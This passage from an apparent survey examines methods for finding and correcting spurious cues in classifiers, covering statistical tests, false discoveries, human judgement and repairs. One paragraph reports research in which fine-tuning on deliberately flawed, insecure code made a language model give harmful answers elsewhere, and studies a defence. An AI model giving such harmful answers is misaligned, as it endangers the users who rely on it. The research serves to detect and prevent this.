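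The agent also found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Nobody had to name these cues first, which is a major advantage over TCAV. But the final check compares separately generated scenes, so other things may differ too, such as a teacher's clothes and posture. Editing only the background of the same picture would be a stronger test.

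### UNMASK: from correlation to reliance

*UNMASK*, which found links with length and formatting in human preference data, also tests whether a text classifier uses the links the method finds. Its main experiment uses the MNLI dataset, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

A language model read 5,000 sentence pairs without their labels and proposed 625 surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It wrote each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any pair. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172 patterns. The researchers tested which of these predicted a label in one part of the data, repeated the test on another part, and kept the ten highest-ranked patterns.

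They then tested whether two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on the ten patterns. First, they checked whether each classifier chose the linked label too often on cue-conflicting pairs. Next, a language model rewrote pairs to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. The pattern's program checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the right answer was unchanged. The researchers counted a classifier as relying on a pattern if removing the pattern lowered the average probability of the linked label by more than three percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

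BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa used six. The table shows four of the patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the linked label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Both |
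| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first; "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first; "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither |

A strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it, but the last row, which *UNMASK* cites as evidence, doesn't establish this. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by more than removing the pattern in the row above, which passed the test. The difference is that the researchers had only 27 usable pairs for the last pattern. They calculated that a test this small had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw. Given their test statistic, the 95% confidence interval for the 7.4-point fall would run from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 2.

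*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, warns against this reading of a non-significant result. It recommends supporting a claim that an effect is negligible by testing whether the effect is smaller than a threshold fixed in advance. The evidence that RoBERTa does not use the pattern in the third row is better, because 78 pairs showed almost no change.

Flawed edits also limit what the test can show. A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the right answer and 98 removed the pattern. All but one of the edits that changed the right answer were in the sentence-pair task, where, on a strict reading, 5 of 50 edits failed. If changes to the right answer lowered the linked label's probability by 50 points in a tenth of the edited pairs, that alone would lower the average by 5 points. This could explain much of the weakest effects but not the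 15-point fall for shared words.

Removing a pattern doesn't always remove what it stands for. In one example, the second sentence said that "neither" Hindu "nor" Buddhist temples in Nepal may use the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. The rewritten sentence said that they "cannot" use it because the style is "unknown". The program accepted this as having no negation because "cannot" was missing from its word list. Such edits would make a classifier seem to rely on negation less than it does.

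The same edit removed four overlapping patterns at once, so we can't attribute its effect to any one of them. In another test, on toxic comments, the researchers found that both classifiers used all ten discovered patterns when an edit could remove several at once. When they removed only one pattern at a time, the effect of interjections on BERT was no longer statistically significant.

On film reviews, the researchers found strong links between words such as "terrible" and the label, but BERT passed the test for none of the 13 patterns they could check. They expected this, because such words are part of what the task measures. But the edits had to keep the review's sentiment, so an edit could replace "terrible" with another negative expression. The result therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but it may still depend on words that express sentiment.

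### False discoveries in large searches

Searching through many features produces false alarms even if each test is sound. If an autoencoder has 32,000 features and none is related to the label, testing each one at the usual 5% level will flag about 1,600 of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration of this problem, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions they tested. *The Dead Salmons* reproduces the effect with a BERT network that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Some of the network's internal features still had "significant" correlations with the sentiment of 300 film reviews.

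A standard remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *UNMASK* uses. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha .$$

False discovery rate control is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results below $\alpha$. *UNMASK* tested 172 patterns against three labels, and about 26 of these 516 tests would pass at the 5% level by chance if no pattern were related to any label. The procedure accepted only results with p-values below about 0.004.

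Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs, which are fake copies of the features. A program generates a knockoff for each feature so that it has the same correlations with the other features, but without using the labels. A single classifier then receives all the features and all the knockoffs. If $\beta_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its knockoff, the feature's score is

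$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| .$$

If a feature adds no information about the label, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many large positive ones arose by chance. To limit the expected share of false discoveries to $q$, the method selects features whose scores are at least $t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

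$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q .$$

For example, if 50 features score at least 0.2 and four score −0.2 or lower, the ratio is 5/50, or 10%.

Enkhbayar applied this to features from Pythia-70M, the language model in the SHIFT experiment, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Of the 512 features tested, 129 passed with $q = 0.1$, so about 13 of them might be false discoveries. The other 75% may have failed because their signal is weak or because another feature carries the same information, so the test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that they carry no relevant signal.

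The 10% limit is also less certain than it sounds. It requires knockoffs that match the joint distribution of the features, but the method generates them from a bell-shaped distribution, which is an imperfect match because autoencoder features are often zero. The choice of features may matter more to someone looking for an unknown cue. Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, which could easily leave out a cue that appears in few texts.

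Enkhbayar acknowledges that correcting for the number of tests also doesn't establish that the model uses a feature. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about the words in its input, and those words may truly predict the label. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If a feature predicts the label equally well in that copy, it isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

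### Correlation, reliance and lost accuracy

These tests support three different claims:

| Claim | Test that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The feature predicts the label in the data | Measure the link, correct for the number of tests and repeat on new data | Whether the model uses the feature |
| The model relies on the feature | Change only the feature and measure the change in the prediction | How many mistakes this causes |
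| The model is less accurate on a group | Compare accuracy on a fair sample of the group with accuracy on the whole class | Why the model does worse |

Lower accuracy on a group and reliance on a spurious cue need separate evidence, because a model can have either without the other. A detector that misses stop signs because snow covers them is less accurate in snow, but it isn't relying on a spurious cue. The background-only cow model relies entirely on a spurious cue, but it makes no mistakes as long as every cow stands on grass.

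Two models can also rely on the same cue with very different consequences. Both BERT and RoBERTa met *UNMASK*'s criterion for using shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows from the first. *UNMASK* also evaluated them on HANS, a test set that includes pairs for which this rule gives the wrong answer, such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". RoBERTa classified 80.5% of these word-overlap exceptions correctly and BERT only 9.5%, although BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs was 84.6%.

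## Does deciding what is spurious require a person?

Tests of reliance can show that BERT treats words shared by two sentences as a sign that one follows from the other, but not that those words are irrelevant to the task. Many researchers think that only a person can decide that.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* holds that whether a feature is spurious depends on the task and its intended solution. The habitat in a photograph is irrelevant if a model's job is to recognise a bird by its body, but it is probably the best evidence in the picture if the job is to predict where the bird lives. The photographs and labels could be identical in both cases, so the intended solution can't be determined from the training data. On this argument, someone who knows the intention has to judge each candidate cue.

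Bell and Wang illustrate the first premise with an ImageNet photograph of a person proudly holding up a fish. The photograph is labeled "tench", the species of the fish. ImageNet has labels for "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant. The photographer may well have thought the angler was the subject.

Müller and colleagues give a different reason in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023). They call human judgement inevitable because a model learns only from statistics and has little information about the world beyond its dataset. In their COVID-19 X-rays, patients with the disease appeared closer to the scanner than patients without it. A person knows that distance from a scanner isn't a symptom, but the images don't contain that information.

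These two reasons call for different remedies because general knowledge about scanners and symptoms could come from something other than a person, but the intention behind a task has to come from whoever set it.

### The same data with opposite answers

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a version of the second premise. Their example uses images of a handwritten 0 or 1 in one of two colours. Either the shape or the colour can match the label, and in 10,000 images the matches would be:

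| What matches the label | Images |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 6,375 |
| Colour only | 2,125 |
| Shape only | 1,125 |
| Neither | 375 |

Two processes could have produced this table. In the first, the label records the shape but is wrong 25% of the time, and colour is a spurious cue that matches the label in 80% of one half of the data and 90% of the other. In the second, the label records the colour but is wrong 15% of the time, and shape is the spurious cue, matching the label in 80% of one half and 70% of the other. Someone who has only the pooled images and labels can't tell which process produced them. Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity exists for a broad class of datasets.

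They then tested EIIL, an algorithm from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), on both versions. EIIL finds the feature an ordinary model relies on most and divides the data into parts so that the feature's correlation with the label varies as much as possible between them. It then trains a new model to avoid that feature. In the test images, the spurious cue matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL suppressed colour in both versions, so its accuracy was 67.2% when shape was the intended feature but only 17.8% when colour was.

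The proof shows that some information must come from outside the images and labels, but it doesn't show that a person has to judge each cue. A record of which half each image came from is enough. A method that used this record to look for features with the same relation to the label in both halves reached 66.4% and 84.7%, without anyone specifying whether shape or colour was relevant. Lin and colleagues show that other records, such as the time or place of each observation, can also be enough under certain conditions.

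Someone still has to choose the records. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every possible dataset, so requiring a model to generalise means little until someone specifies where. Cows might appear on grass as often in photographs from another city as in the training data, but less often in photographs from another continent. The correlation with grass would then look spurious only when tested on the second set, and the choice of test set depends on where the developer means to use the model.

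### Statistical stand-ins for irrelevance

Many discovery methods avoid the question of intention by looking for a measurable property that spurious cues tend to have. They may look for features that are easy to learn, features missing from a small minority of examples, or concepts that have a high weight but are rarely active. Each method can work without a human judge when spurious cues do have the property it looks for.

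The strength of a feature's link to the label is a poor way to decide whether the feature is spurious. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured this link by mutual information, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. It found comparable values for facial expressions and superficial visual features in RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of actors expressing emotions.

Surprise is a more promising recent stand-in. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained further on a narrow task. Earlier researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. The training examples all came from a prompt asking for deliberately hidden flaws, as a malicious programmer might write them. The paper treats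 this malicious persona as a cue that accompanied the task.

Their method needs no label for the persona. It assumes that the persona pushes the model's weights in the same direction in every example, while the task pushes them in many directions, because writing a database vulnerability differs from leaving a password in the code. It also assumes that the persona surprises the original model more than the task does and so pushes harder. The largest single direction in the weight change should then be the persona. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a lower limit on how closely it matches the persona's true direction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a very large dataset,

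$$\text{match} \ge 1-\frac{2m}{a\sqrt{r}},$$

where $a$ is the average strength of the persona's push, $m$ is the strength of the task's average push, and $r$ is the number of directions the task involves. With fewer examples the guarantee is weaker, especially if the task's push varies a lot from one example to the next. If the persona pushes five times as hard as the task and the task involves 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9 in a very large dataset. If they push equally hard and the task involves four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

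When the researchers repeated the training but blocked changes in the direction they had found, a coding model gave no misaligned answers and kept 98% of what it had learned about the task. This is strong evidence that the direction mattered. The result also fits an earlier experiment in which the same insecure code did not make a model misaligned when it was presented as teaching material.

But surprising features aren't always unwanted. A company might train a model on replies to customers, all written in an unusual house style that it wants the model to adopt. The style would be consistent and surprising, so the method could identify it as the spurious factor and suppress it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues correctly argue that their theorem doesn't apply when its assumptions fail, but the program still returns a largest direction. They suggest that users inspect this direction and use domain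 knowledge to decide whether to remove it.

### Programs that propose, name and test cues

Language models now do much of the work that people used to do before deciding whether a cue is spurious. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), GPT-4o proposed the cue behind a model's error, which people then checked and refined. *SpurLens* (2025) automatically ranks candidate cues for models that handle both images and text. For each candidate, such as grass, it compares the model's performance on the images that score highest for grass and on those that score lowest. If the model recognises the cow in 95% of the first set and 60% of the second, the gap is 35 percentage points. *SpurLens* selects the candidate with the largest gap as the most influential cue. This is reasonable only if the list of candidates contains no relevant features, since a clear view of the cow's head would also produce a gap.

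Naming a cue used to require someone to look at a cluster or heatmap, or to listen to a recording. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) automates this step for sound. The method finds the segments of each recording that explain a classifier's decision. A model that handles both sound and language writes an open-ended description of each segment, and a language model then combines the descriptions into a few concepts for each class. The method needs no access to the classifier's internals.

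The classifiers in the test had learned four shortcuts, and the method clearly named three of them. It described the fourth, wind, only as "Continuous Sound". It correctly reported no shortcuts for the clean classifiers. It also misidentified some sounds, such as describing applause as an explosion.

A vague name matters because deciding whether a correlation is spurious depends on it. Anyone who read that a classifier recognised birdsong by wind would suspect a fault, but "Continuous Sound" would seem a good reason to label a recording as an engine. Four shortcuts are also too few to estimate how often the names would be good enough.

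Agents go further by testing their own proposals. Li and colleagues evaluated SAIA, the agent that found CLIP's reliance on classrooms, on 130 artificial models with known cues. Each model combined an object detector with a second component that lowered the score when a certain attribute was missing. The agent did better when it could check its conclusion on new images and revise it. It did worse with unusual cues, as in an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors limit the explanations it proposes. This is a serious weakness in a search for unknown cues, which are often ones that nobody would expect.

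The agent also tended to miss second cues. In five further models, the score was high only if two attributes were present, for example a bench that was wooden and on a beach. The agent identified both attributes in 80% of these cases. In another five, either attribute was enough, and the agent identified both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. A developer who removed the reported cue could be left with a model that still relied on the other.

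### A language model as the judge of relevance

SAIA reports what a model relies on and leaves the user to decide whether that is acceptable. *UNMASK* automates part of this decision. It gives a language model a definition of the task and prompts it for patterns that correlate with the labels but aren't essential to the task.

This worked fairly well on a dataset of online comments used for toxicity detection. The language model proposed 1,695 patterns, and filtering and statistical tests reduced them to ten. Six of the ten contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities, and together they covered all eight identities that the dataset's creators had labelled by hand except "male" and "female". A simpler method, which ranked single words by their association with toxicity, returned ten kinds of insult and none of the identities. General knowledge probably helped the language model,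 since recognizing that "Muslim" and "idiot" are different kinds of evidence requires it.

But *UNMASK*'s final ten patterns also included derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's estimated probability of toxicity by 66.8 percentage points, the largest effect of any pattern. BERT clearly relies on insults, but insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. *UNMASK* treats words such as "terrible" as part of what the task measures in film reviews, although a review can be negative without them. It would be inconsistent to call "idiot" spurious because a comment can be toxic without it.

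The same weakness appears in the film reviews, where all ten patterns selected from each of two collections were evaluative language, although the prompt specified patterns irrelevant to the task. A later test of whether BERT relied on the patterns filtered out those it could check, but it couldn't filter out the insults, because BERT does use them.

Sometimes the task description is too vague to settle whether a pattern is spurious. In the safety part of RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences between answers, the strongest pattern *UNMASK* found was a request for personal information followed by a refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. In the validation data, people preferred every matching answer. Refusing may be the right response if the goal is to reward safe behaviour, but the wording of the refusal is a spurious cue if the goal is to reward careful judgement rather than stock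 apologies. A definition such as "choose the answer that people prefer" doesn't specify which goal is meant.

A person could define what counts as spurious in one sentence, and the program could then apply that rule to every candidate. For toxicity, the rule might be "insults count as evidence, but the group a comment mentions does not". Writing it is much less work than judging each cue separately, as the crowd workers did in *Spuriosity Rankings*. The computing is also cheap, since a full *UNMASK* run on the sentence-pair task costs about $10 in fees. But people may not think to write the rule until they have seen the cue.

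### How reliable people are as judges

People know what they intend but can judge badly. In interactive debugging, the order in which people see explanations may affect their feedback. Someone who has just seen several good explanations might trust the model and overlook a bad one, while someone who saw the bad ones first might reject everything that follows.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, 2025) reports two studies, with 713 participants in total, of how the order of correct and wrong explanations affects people's trust and the quality of their corrections. The studies varied the order within and between debugging sessions. Order had only small and inconsistent effects, and the corrections were generally satisfactory. A large effect would have been hard to miss with this many participants, so order is probably not a major obstacle.

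People seem to be worse at telling whether their feedback is working. In an experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), participants thought a system had become more accurate and its explanations more relevant by the final round. The level of feedback they gave made no significant difference to these impressions. A user's impression of improvement is therefore weak evidence that the corrections removed a cue.

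A more basic problem is that people can't perceive some of the patterns that models use. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) raises this alongside the cost of human annotation. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) asked 20 volunteers which of three large collections each of 100 photographs came from. Most were right 40% to 60% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 84.7% for a neural network. The volunteers noticed some simple signs, such as the white backgrounds common in one collection, but the network evidently used much more.

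The gap is similar for text. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), two machine-learning researchers studied samples from two collections of web pages, C4 and FineWeb, then sorted 100 new samples by source. Their average accuracy was 63%, compared with 88% for a small language model. Even specialists who know that a difference exists may be unable to find it.

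The best-known medical case is race. *Reading Race* (2021) found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.94 in one chest X-ray collection. A team that included four radiologists examined a sample of the heatmaps and found no pattern that could explain the predictions. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes the signal as diffuse and cites work that identified race from the distribution of grey levels alone, without their positions in the image.

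A diagnostic model doesn't necessarily use race just because a network can detect it, and nobody could tell whether the model does by looking at the X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* also cites evidence that models trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that they had learned little or no racial shortcut.

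These cases are a strong objection to relying on human inspection, but a person still has to decide what the model should not depend on. People can decide that a diagnosis of pneumonia should not depend on race without being able to see race in an X-ray. Zech and colleagues could treat the hospital of origin as irrelevant without knowing every mark that revealed it. Once someone has named an unwanted influence, people can look for it with a statistical test such as OSCAR.

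## Are the discovered groups good enough to repair a model?

Once people have decided that a cue is irrelevant, they can use the output of the discovery method to correct the model. Many correction methods require labels showing which training images contain the cue, and a discovery method can supply them when nobody has labeled the images by hand. Errors in these labels carry over into the corrected model, so repair is a demanding test of discovery. For example, a rough cluster of cows on sand may be enough for a person to notice the sand, but these correction methods require identifying which images show cows on sand.

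### Three repairs that need labels

Group DRO changes how much each group counts during training. If $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ with label $y$, the method looks for the weights that minimise

$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the data in group $g$. A network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so the method has nothing to work on. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO with standard settings did no better than ordinary training on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for both. A strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting everything, raised it to 86.7%. Small groups also carry over worse to new images, so the researchers added an allowance of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ images. By this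 formula, 8 cows on sand get seven times the allowance of 392 cows on grass.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* keeps a trained network's features and trains only a new last layer, using a small set of images in which every group is equally common. This works if the network has learned the relevant feature but gives it too little weight. In one test, a network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when the background was plain grey, which shows that it had learned to recognise the birds. On the standard Waterbirds data, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. However, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the method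 on medical data and concluded that the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

Projection removes a concept direction from the embeddings, usually without any retraining. If $v$ is the cue's direction, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the average embedding of images without the cue, Anders and colleagues replace each embedding $x$ with

$$h(x) = (I - vv^{\top})\,x + vv^{\top}z .$$

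This moves every image to the same position along $v$ and leaves all other directions unchanged. Anders and colleagues call it a strong assumption that all other concepts lie in directions perpendicular to $v$.

The direction $v$ depends on which images are compared. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 2 if the photograph has a tag and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The model doubles the first number, adds the second and answers "cow" if the total is positive. Seven eighths of the tagged photographs show cows, and seven eighths of the untagged ones show camels. The average difference between all tagged and all untagged photographs is (2, 1.5), which gives the unit vector $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. Comparing only cows with cows gives the correct direction, (1, 0).

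| Photograph | Original score | After projection, comparing cows only | After projection, comparing all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow with tag | 5 | 1 | −0.83 |
| Camel with tag | 3 | −1 | −0.19 |
| Cow without tag | 1 | 1 | −1.31 |
| Camel without tag | −1 | −1 | −0.67 |

Removing the correct direction fixes the model's one mistake, the camel with the tag. The other direction contains part of the animal, and removing it makes the model call everything a camel, including the untagged cow it had classified correctly. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* calls this kind of harm to clean images "collateral damage". *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tries to reduce it by making the concept directions perpendicular, and finds that this locates a planted timestamp more precisely.

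Even projection benefits from accurate group labels, because comparing tagged cows with untagged cows requires finding the rare untagged ones. Random labeling mistakes within a class are fairly harmless, since they shrink the average difference between the groups without changing its direction. Systematic mistakes are worse, because if the labels mark the wrong feature, projection removes that feature and leaves the spurious cue in place.

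### Labels from SpRAy

In their *Reproducibility study* of April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested whether a discovery method can supply labels good enough to repair a model. The cues in their five datasets include a light or dark background, a watermark, gender, the hospital of origin and the size of an object. They typically used 800 training images, 8 of them from a minority group, and 200 validation images, 2 of them from that group. Setting aside a fifth of the 1,000 cow and camel photographs for validation would give the same numbers. Delzer and Bender ran each repair method that needs labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps.

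Running the repair with both SpRAy's labels and the true ones matters because a repair can fail even with perfect labels. If it fails only with SpRAy's labels, those labels are the problem. If it fails with both, we learn little about SpRAy.

SpRAy struggled with more complex cues and with small minority groups. The clusters described earlier followed a black bar in the tissue images and background colour in the portraits, so they were wrong as labels for hospital and gender.

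Such errors make reweighting less effective in the cow example. The 800 training images include 392 cows on grass and 8 on sand. With perfect labels, giving the two groups equal weight raises the weighted share of cows on sand from 2% to 50%. But if the discovery method finds 6 of the 8 cows on sand and mistakenly adds 6 on grass to that group, equal weights raise the share to only about 25%. That is still a large improvement, and a model trained with these weights might rely much less on the background. If the labels instead mark something unrelated to the background, the share stays near 2% and reweighting does not fix the problem.

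Other methods may supply better labels. Han and Zou noted that earlier methods that infer groups had significantly lower worst-group accuracy than methods given the true ones, but their own method, GIC, nearly matched the latter. Combined with a repair that blends pairs of images, GIC's labels sometimes did better than the official ones, perhaps because GIC groups images that look alike. GIC needs comparison data with a different mix of groups, but Han and Zou note that resampling the training images unevenly can provide it.

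### Repairs with perfect labels

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), Delzer, Bender and their colleagues compared counterfactual knowledge distillation with repairs that used perfect group labels, and found distillation the most consistently effective. It needs no group labels, because a teacher judges altered images instead. Each score is the average of the accuracies on the four groups, so 50% is chance. For the first four datasets, the researchers used 1,000 images and a strong spurious correlation.

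| Method | Squares | Smiling (watermark) | Blond hair (gender) | Tumours (hospital) | Follicles (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Projection | 78.6% | 65.9% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| Penalty on the cue's direction | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
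| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

The follicle images come from a real problem in toxicology. The task is to distinguish two stages of rat egg follicles by the layers of cells around the egg, but follicles in the later stage are usually also larger.

Perfect labels hardly helped last-layer retraining on the squares and the smiling faces. One reason is that with 8 training images in the smallest group, a balanced set has only 32, which is very few for fitting a layer that may have hundreds of inputs. Counterfactuals avoid this problem by adding new images to the rare groups.

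But the counterfactual repairs relied on outside information from a teacher. In most experiments the teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which someone who doesn't know the cue wouldn't have. A human teacher also improved the model on the squares, while a teacher that judged at random reduced its accuracy to chance, so the benefit came from the judgements and not from the extra images. The results also depended on the image generator. With one alternative, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1%, and with another, accuracy on the tumours fell from 55.3% to 48.4%.

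Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) compared projection and counterfactuals in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, using the same classifier, built on the embeddings of a fixed network. Projection removed 53.4% of the remaining error on the squares and 22.6% on blond hair, while counterfactuals removed 84.7% and 70.6%. The researchers attribute the gap to large models spreading a concept over several redundant directions, so that removing one leaves the rest. A failed projection therefore doesn't prove that someone found the wrong concept.

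They also compared judging images in groups with judging them separately. Their generator changes one internal direction at a time, so a person can judge a whole direction from a collage of examples. On the squares, this removed 80.1% of the error, compared with 79.2% for separate judgements. On blond hair, it removed 20.9%, compared with 32.7%, because the directions mixed several features and each judgement accepted or rejected all of a direction's images together. These are single runs, but they suggest that labelling whole clusters is good enough when the clusters are clean and removes much less of the error when they mix features.

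### Choosing settings with two validation images

Most repairs have settings, such as the strength of a penalty, which researchers usually choose to maximize worst-group accuracy on validation images. With only two images of cows on sand in the validation set, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Suppose one setting produces a model that correctly classifies 90% of all cows on sand, and another produces a model that correctly classifies 60%. On two such images, the better model scores higher only 55% of the time. The two tie 38% of the time, and the worse model scores higher the remaining 7%. Trying many settings also raises the chance that a poor model will look perfectly repaired. A model that gets each conflicting image right half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four in the validation set correctly. Among 20 such models with independent errors, there is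 a 72% chance that at least one does so.

Delzer and Bender conclude that the shortage of minority examples makes the choice of settings unreliable. True labels don't solve this, because they identify the two cows on sand but don't provide more of them. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 64 images. If 2% of cows stand on sand, getting 64 images of them would require 3,200 photographs of cows.

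In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) show the same trade-off in simulations on artificial data with known groups. With 26,000 training points, choosing settings by the loss on the worst group improved results for that group. With 260, doing so was unreliable, and for one method it made the worst group's results worse. They advise choosing settings by the overall loss when data are scarce.

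That advice is risky when the data contain a spurious correlation. In the cow example, overall accuracy would select the background-only model, by 98% to 97%. *Just Train Twice* (2021) found that the worst-group accuracy of several repairs fell sharply on Waterbirds and CelebA when their settings were chosen by average accuracy. Average accuracy therefore favours models that use the cue, but the alternative measure is too noisy.

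Other measures help in some cases. *Change is Hard* (2023) reports that choosing a model by its worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by only 2.4% on average compared with choosing by the true groups. It was the best measure without group labels on 10 of 12 datasets. It would fail on the cow photographs, though, because the background-only model scores 98% on both classes. For data with many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends averaging the accuracy of the three worst groups, which led to better worst-group accuracy on test images than using only the worst group. Averaging can reduce the noise, but it still requires knowing the groups.

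Feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, is a more promising measure for small datasets. Each of the 200 validation images, including the 196 cue-aligned ones, can produce a counterfactual, so the score can change in steps of half a percentage point.

### Repairs based on discovered concepts

S2COPE, a concept-based method from June 2026, used the concepts it discovered to label a cue, coloured patches, in real medical images of skin. Of the images it flagged, 95.5% had patches (precision), and it flagged 83.4% of all the images that had them (recall). After filtering and retraining, the error rate induced by the patches fell from 74.9% to 59.9%.

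The fall is substantial, but most of the errors remained even though the labels were good. The missed images may be part of the reason. In the skin-cancer collection used by Le and colleagues in 2024, 8,349 benign images and no malignant ones had patches. At a recall of 83.4%, filtering would leave about 1,390 patched images, all benign. Patches would be rarer but would still perfectly predict that an image is benign, and a network could easily learn this. Filtering can therefore require much higher recall than a person needs to recognise the cue.

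S2COPE's result is also only a partial test of discovery, because the researchers used known patch labels to choose what to filter. Without those labels, someone would have had to recognise which of the discovered concepts represented the patches and decide that they were irrelevant.

Bender and colleagues left that decision to a person. Their program searches a public dictionary of 6,144 sparse autoencoder features for those that affect a given classifier. It alters images along each feature and counts how often the classifier's prediction flips, including only cases where the intended feature changed. This check removed many false positives. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, a feature named "hertfordshire" seemed to flip 309 predictions when the program changed only the embeddings, but only 4 flips remained in the full test on altered images.

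The researchers had strengthened the link between fireboats and jets of water in that classifier's training data, and the jet ranked first. After one round of counterfactual repair, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet and from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. We would expect this pattern if the repair reduced the classifier's reliance on the jet. But the researchers had used the same dictionary feature to select the training images, so recovering it was a check on the method rather than a discovery.

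A second classifier was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs of freight and passenger cars. The search found that it relied on rail tracks, which nobody had reported before, and on graffiti, which other researchers had reported. Repairing the reliance on tracks raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 96.4% to 97.2%. The evidence that this repair worked is much weaker than the evidence that the classifier relied on tracks, because the test set had only 28 freight cars with tracks. Classifying one more of them correctly would raise the average by 0.9 percentage points, slightly more than the whole improvement.

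### When another cue takes over

A repair can remove a model's dependence on one cue and leave it dependent on another. Suppose 90% of the cow photographs and 10% of the camel photographs also have a photographer's tag, whatever the background. Someone discovers the background cue and gives the four groups equal weight. The background no longer predicts the animal, but the tag still does, and a model that switches to the tag is right 90% of the time in every group. Its worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%, so the repair looks excellent, even though the model is wrong about every cow without a tag.

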